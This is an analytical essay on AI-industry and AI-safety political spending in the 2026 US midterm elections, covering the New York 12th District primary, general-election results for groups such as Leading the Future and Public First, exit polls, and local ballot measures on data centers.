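*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, the AI industry's main political network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together. The network wants light regulation and a federal law that overrides state laws. It supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

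The Public First network, which wants stronger safeguards, also has a committee for each party so that each committee can address that party's voters. Gage reports that Anthropic had given the network's nonprofit arm $40 million by the election, twice the sum it announced in February. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers also gave to the network's super PACs. The nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't tell how much the network depends on Anthropic. In April, Anthropic was the only donor the nonprofit had disclosed, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

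Groups that favor regulation had outspent the industry's groups on congressional candidates by November 6, $44.4 million to $27.9 million, according to the campaign finance filings that Gage used. The $44.4 million includes spending by Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together. Another tracker, which Stan cites, put the total for all AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 seats. The trackers may classify groups differently, and the final reports weren't due until December 3.

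These sums are large for a new issue but small for an American election. Outside groups spent $3.69 billion in total on House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026), so AI groups supplied about 2 percent of it. They probably spent more than half their money on primaries, since WYSU (2026) reported that they had spent $43.3 million by late June.

Few of the advertisements in those primaries were about AI. In Illinois in March, the AI and cryptocurrency industries flooded the Democratic primaries with commercials and fliers that only occasionally alluded to either industry, according to Fortune (2026). A group that wants a friendly vote in Congress first needs its candidate to win, so it talks about whatever moves voters, and very few voters ranked AI as their top issue. Leading the Future had another reason to avoid the subject, because most voters in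 both parties want the rules it opposes. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* pointed out that the crypto industry had earlier spent tens of millions of dollars to elect a friendly Congress without trying to sell voters on crypto.

This makes the results harder to interpret, because a voter who chose a candidate after seeing ads about immigration hasn't expressed a view on AI safety, and the winner knows that.

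By the fall, Democrats had become much more willing to mention the industry. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democratic campaigns ran ads about technology companies or AI, compared with two such ads between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies, and its count includes attacks on Elon Musk's donations and on tax breaks for data centers. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Montana ad that showed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction, and a Trump-backed super PAC that attacked Democrats over their links to data centers.

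### New York's 12th District

The most expensive fight between the two networks was in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the June 23 primary effectively chose its next member of Congress. Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, had entered the race in October 2025, the same week Scott Wiener announced his campaign for Congress in San Francisco.

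Leading the Future made Bores its first target and spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him. Some of its ads attacked his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. Public First spent about $15 million to support him, a third of what all pro-regulation groups spent on candidates in the whole election. Fortune (2026) reported that the two sides together spent $27 million. Allies of Public First probably spent much of the rest. Gage lists two of them: You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, and Dream NYC, whose donors include staff of Anthropic and OpenAI.

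Bores came second to Micah Lasher, a fellow state assemblymember who had once worked for the district's retiring congressman. Neither AI network had spent much on Lasher. He told both in his victory speech that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on children, jobs or the environment.

The industry spent $8 million on the race, and Leading the Future could claim that it had kept a leading AI legislator out of Congress and that other legislators would notice. But Lasher, who won the seat, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

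The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). Being the industry's chief enemy gave Bores publicity and gave donors a reason to support him. But candidates often become better known during a campaign, and Bores also had $15 million in help, so nobody can isolate the effect of the attacks.

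Public First achieved less with its money. Its side outspent the industry by about two to one and lost to Lasher, who needed neither side's money. The race may have made AI prominent enough for Lasher to promise regulation, but he might have promised it anyway. In his speech, he treated Anthropic's money and the industry's as the same kind of interference, which is a problem for any safety group backed by an AI company. If groups such as Guardrails Alliance succeed in making AI money a political liability, some voters won't distinguish between the donors.

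### The November results

The table below lists the main general-election candidates that each group supported or opposed. It combines Gage's lists with information from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). It leaves out most of the safe seats, where Leading the Future won regularly.

| Group | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First: Democrats it supported | Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | All 4 won |
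| Public First: Republicans it supported | Senator Pete Ricketts (Nebraska), Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) | Only Ricketts won |
| Leading the Future: Republicans it supported | Darline Graham (South Carolina, Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) | All 3 lost |
| Leading the Future: Democrat it supported | Jared Moskowitz (Florida) | Won |
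| Alliance for a Better Future: Republicans it supported | Susan Collins (Maine), Mike Rogers (Michigan), Ashley Hinson (Iowa), Roger Marshall (Kansas), all for the Senate | All 4 lost |
| Tomorrow Together: Republicans it opposed | Senators Jon Husted (Ohio) and Roger Marshall (Kansas), and House members Juan Ciscomani, Tom Barrett, Derrick Van Orden and Rob Bresnahan | All 6 lost |
| Guardrails Alliance: candidates it opposed | Husted, Flint, Buckhout and Jay Feely (Arizona), all Republicans, and Jimmy Gomez (California), a Democrat | All 5 lost |

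Most of these results appear in at least two reports. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also reports six wins out of six for Tomorrow Together. White's account, from the morning after the election, agrees with Gage's on every race that both describe as decided. Flint's, Feely's and Gomez's races were still too close to call that morning, and Gage recorded all three as defeats two days later.

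Gage credits Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance with defeating 11 targets out of 11, but both groups opposed Husted, so they defeated ten different people. Nine were Republicans, and the Democratic wave could explain their losses. The exception is Gomez, but his opponent was also on the left, and one race in Los Angeles is weak evidence.

The amounts spent are less certain than the election results. Leading the Future's largest bet in the general election was on Graham, whose opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Stan put the network's spending on her at $4.8 million, White counted nearly $4.1 million in AI money, and Gage found $3.2 million in the official filings. Some of the money went to primaries, including $960,000 that Public First spent to help Marques win the Republican nomination in Alabama. He won it but lost in November, which makes the spending a failure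 only if Public First wanted him in Congress and not just a friendlier Republican nominee.

The groups' choices didn't always match their causes. In Florida's 25th District, the industry backed Moskowitz, the Democrat, and Public First backed Singer, the Republican. In Michigan, Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that promotes AI, spent about $1 million on Rogers, who had called for slower AI development. Rogers lost to Abdul El-Sayed, who wanted to ban superintelligence. Leading the Future also spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, who had co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act.

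Moran was a strange choice for a network that opposes regulation, but he was likely to win. Industry groups often give to candidates who will win anyway, to earn their goodwill and improve the groups' own records. Fairshake, crypto's main super PAC, boasted that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of its money went to losing candidates. KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026) reports that technology donors there also won mostly by supporting Democrats in safe seats.

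Public First also benefited from this. In October, its network gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting Wiener in a San Francisco district that no Republican could have won. Wiener's victory puts the author of California's AI safety bills in Congress, which could be worth far more than the $3 million. But his victory isn't evidence that voters chose a Democrat over a Republican because of AI.

### Would these Republicans have lost anyway?

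Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and won Senate races in Kansas, Texas and South Carolina. A group that supported Democrats or opposed Republicans in close races was therefore likely to look successful whatever it spent. Husted lost despite having $64 million in crypto money on his side. Tomorrow Together spent a small fraction of that on all six of its races, so it can't claim much credit for his defeat.

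Other rich donors lost too. *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (Gioino, 2026) describes how Elon Musk's candidate in Texas was defeated, along with two billionaires who had paid for their own campaigns. Voters may have been punishing big money in general, or just the party that received most of it.

The best way to judge Public First's Republicans would be to compare them with similar Republicans who had no AI money. White's articles allow a crude comparison, because they mention four Republicans in competitive races who were backed by crypto money but, as far as White reports, not by AI money: Husted in Ohio, Ken Paxton in Texas, Bryan Steil in Wisconsin and Bill Huizenga in Michigan. All four lost, as did all seven Republicans in the table whom Leading the Future or Alliance for a Better Future supported.

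| Republicans in these races | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Public First supported them | 1 | 4 |
| An industry group supported them | 0 | 7 |
| White mentions crypto money for them but no AI money | 0 | 4 |

Public First's Republicans did slightly better than the others, but only because of Ricketts, an incumbent senator in a very Republican state. The safest conclusion is that Republicans in close races mostly lost, regardless of which AI group, if any, supported them.

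A proper comparison would use vote margins, because a candidate can benefit from support and still lose. Suppose Public First backed a Republican in a district that Trump carried by 8 points in 2024, and the candidate lost by 3, a shift of 11 points toward the Democrats. If the average shift against Republicans without AI money in similar districts was 13 points, Public First's candidate did 2 points better than expected, but the table above would show only a defeat.

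Researchers could assemble most of the data for this. They would need each district's 2024 presidential result within its current boundaries, the 2026 result, whether the candidate was an incumbent, forecasters' ratings from before the AI-related spending began, and all spending by other groups. The ratings matter because a group with private polls may drop a candidate who is about to lose, which makes its support look more effective than it was.

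Even then, five Republicans are too few for a precise estimate. Local scandals, weak opponents and other accidents make results differ between similar districts. If a typical difference is 5 points, the average for five candidates has a margin of error of about 4.4 points (1.96 × 5 ÷ √5). Researchers would need about 96 candidates to reduce it to 1 point, and AI groups of every kind spent money in only 68 seats.

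Even a real effect would probably be too small to detect. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that the average effect of ads and other campaign contact on voters' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. They found more persuasion in primaries, where voters can't rely on a party label. A safety group could learn more by listing equally promising primary candidates and choosing at random which to support, though few donors would accept this.

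### The exit poll

In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centers had a major or crucial influence on how they voted. That doesn't mean AI decided the election, since voters could name as many major factors as they liked, and Hiscott and Hendrycks report that more people named other factors, including government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran.

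Far fewer voters named AI in polls that allowed only one answer. In an October poll by The New York Times and Siena, fewer than 0.5 percent of voters called AI or data centers the most important issue in their vote, putting the issue in a tie for 19th place. The economy came first with 22 percent. Reuters and Ipsos found that 3 percent thought AI was the country's most important problem. Hashim and colleagues, who collected these figures, note that AI still ranked above crime and gun policy in a separate Times/Siena poll of battleground states.

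These results can all be true, because a voter who is angry about prices, corruption and a nearby data center might call all three major factors and still say that the economy matters most. None of the polls measured how many people would have voted differently if AI had not been an issue.

To estimate that, pollsters would have to follow the same voters through the year. They could take people who voted Republican in 2024 and were equally worried about prices in the spring of 2026, then check whether those who also worried about AI were more likely to switch to the Democrats. An exit poll can't do this because voters answer all the questions at once. A Democrat who made up her mind in January may have added AI to her reasons in October, after seeing her party's ads about it. The question also combined AI with data centers, so someone who cares only about electricity bills counts the same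 as someone who fears extinction.

AI could still have decided a few close races. Brad Carson of Public First argues that politics is "about stitching together intense voters", even if they are a small part of the electorate. This is how gun owners became powerful. The plan is plausible for the future, but nobody has shown that enough such voters existed in 2026. The day after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

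### Data centers on the ballot

The ballot measures are better evidence of what voters think, because people voted on a policy with no candidate or party attached. Voters voted against data centers in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states. Almost 20 were in Ohio, and the industry's one victory was in Harwood, North Dakota. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban on data centers into its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, put conditions on large developers seeking tax breaks (Merchant 2026, *A generative election*).

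Opponents of data centers probably chose places where they expected to win, so 40 out of 41 exaggerates how the whole country would vote. But that record, in states as different as Florida and Ohio, would be hard to achieve with Democratic votes alone. It fits polls showing that opposition rose among supporters of both parties during 2026.

AI safety advocates can't assume that this majority supports their policies. A town can ban a data center to protect its water supply without wanting AI models tested for dangerous abilities. The measures do show that an AI issue can win support across party lines when voters decide it directly, despite Trump's enthusiasm for building data centers.

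### Plans for 2028

All the groups say they will continue. Leading the Future, which has more than $20 million left, told Politico that "2028 will show who actually cares", according to Gage. Hashim and Irwin expect the group to return with a much more partisan plan. They think it erred by recruiting donors from both parties and then alienating some with partisan moves. Ron Conway, a Democratic donor, reportedly regretted giving it money. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

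If Leading the Future becomes a mainly Republican group, safety donors will be tempted to respond by funding a mainly Democratic one. The two groups could then divide the parties over AI even if neither intended to.

Carson said of Public First's performance, "We showed our might." The network still holds that both parties have to take responsibility for the issue. Guardrails Alliance intends to keep making the industry's money a political liability, while Tomorrow Together is studying how Democrats should talk about AI. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* urges safety advocates to concentrate on those primaries. It predicts that every nominee will sound cautious about AI in the general election, so voters will have the most influence over what a president actually does during the primaries, when they choose the nominees. In response to the objection that AI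 safety should stay nonpartisan, it suggests that advocates also work on conservative arguments and candidates.

Some Republicans want to compete on AI safety. Sean Spicer, once Trump's press secretary, conceded in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (2026) that his party had lost ground on the issue. He proposed turning Trump's voluntary accord with AI companies into law so that Republicans could win the argument by 2028. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect Democrats to divide under the pressure to deliver results, because so many different kinds of Democrats won.

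The results give safety advocates an obvious reason to spend more time with Democrats, who will control both chambers from January 2027, but a much weaker reason to give up on Republicans. Public First would probably have had the opposite record in a Republican wave, and one election is a poor basis for choosing a permanent ally. Many of the surviving Republicans hold safe seats, where the main threat is a primary opponent, so money in Republican primaries may matter more to a cross-party strategy after 2026 than it did before.

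Supporting both parties also has a drawback that didn't exist when Public First was new. The Democrats who defeated four of its Republican candidates will now sit in the House majority, and some may remember that it helped their opponents. One of them is Shomari Figures, who beat Marques in Alabama after Public First spent $960,000 to help Marques.

The one Republican success may mean very little. Public First spent $263,000 on Ricketts in his primary, while Fairshake spent about $13.5 million against his opponent in the general election. If Ricketts feels he owes anyone a favor, it is more likely the crypto industry. His vote on the first AI safety bill to reach the Senate floor will be better evidence of whether the cross-party strategy works than his victory was.
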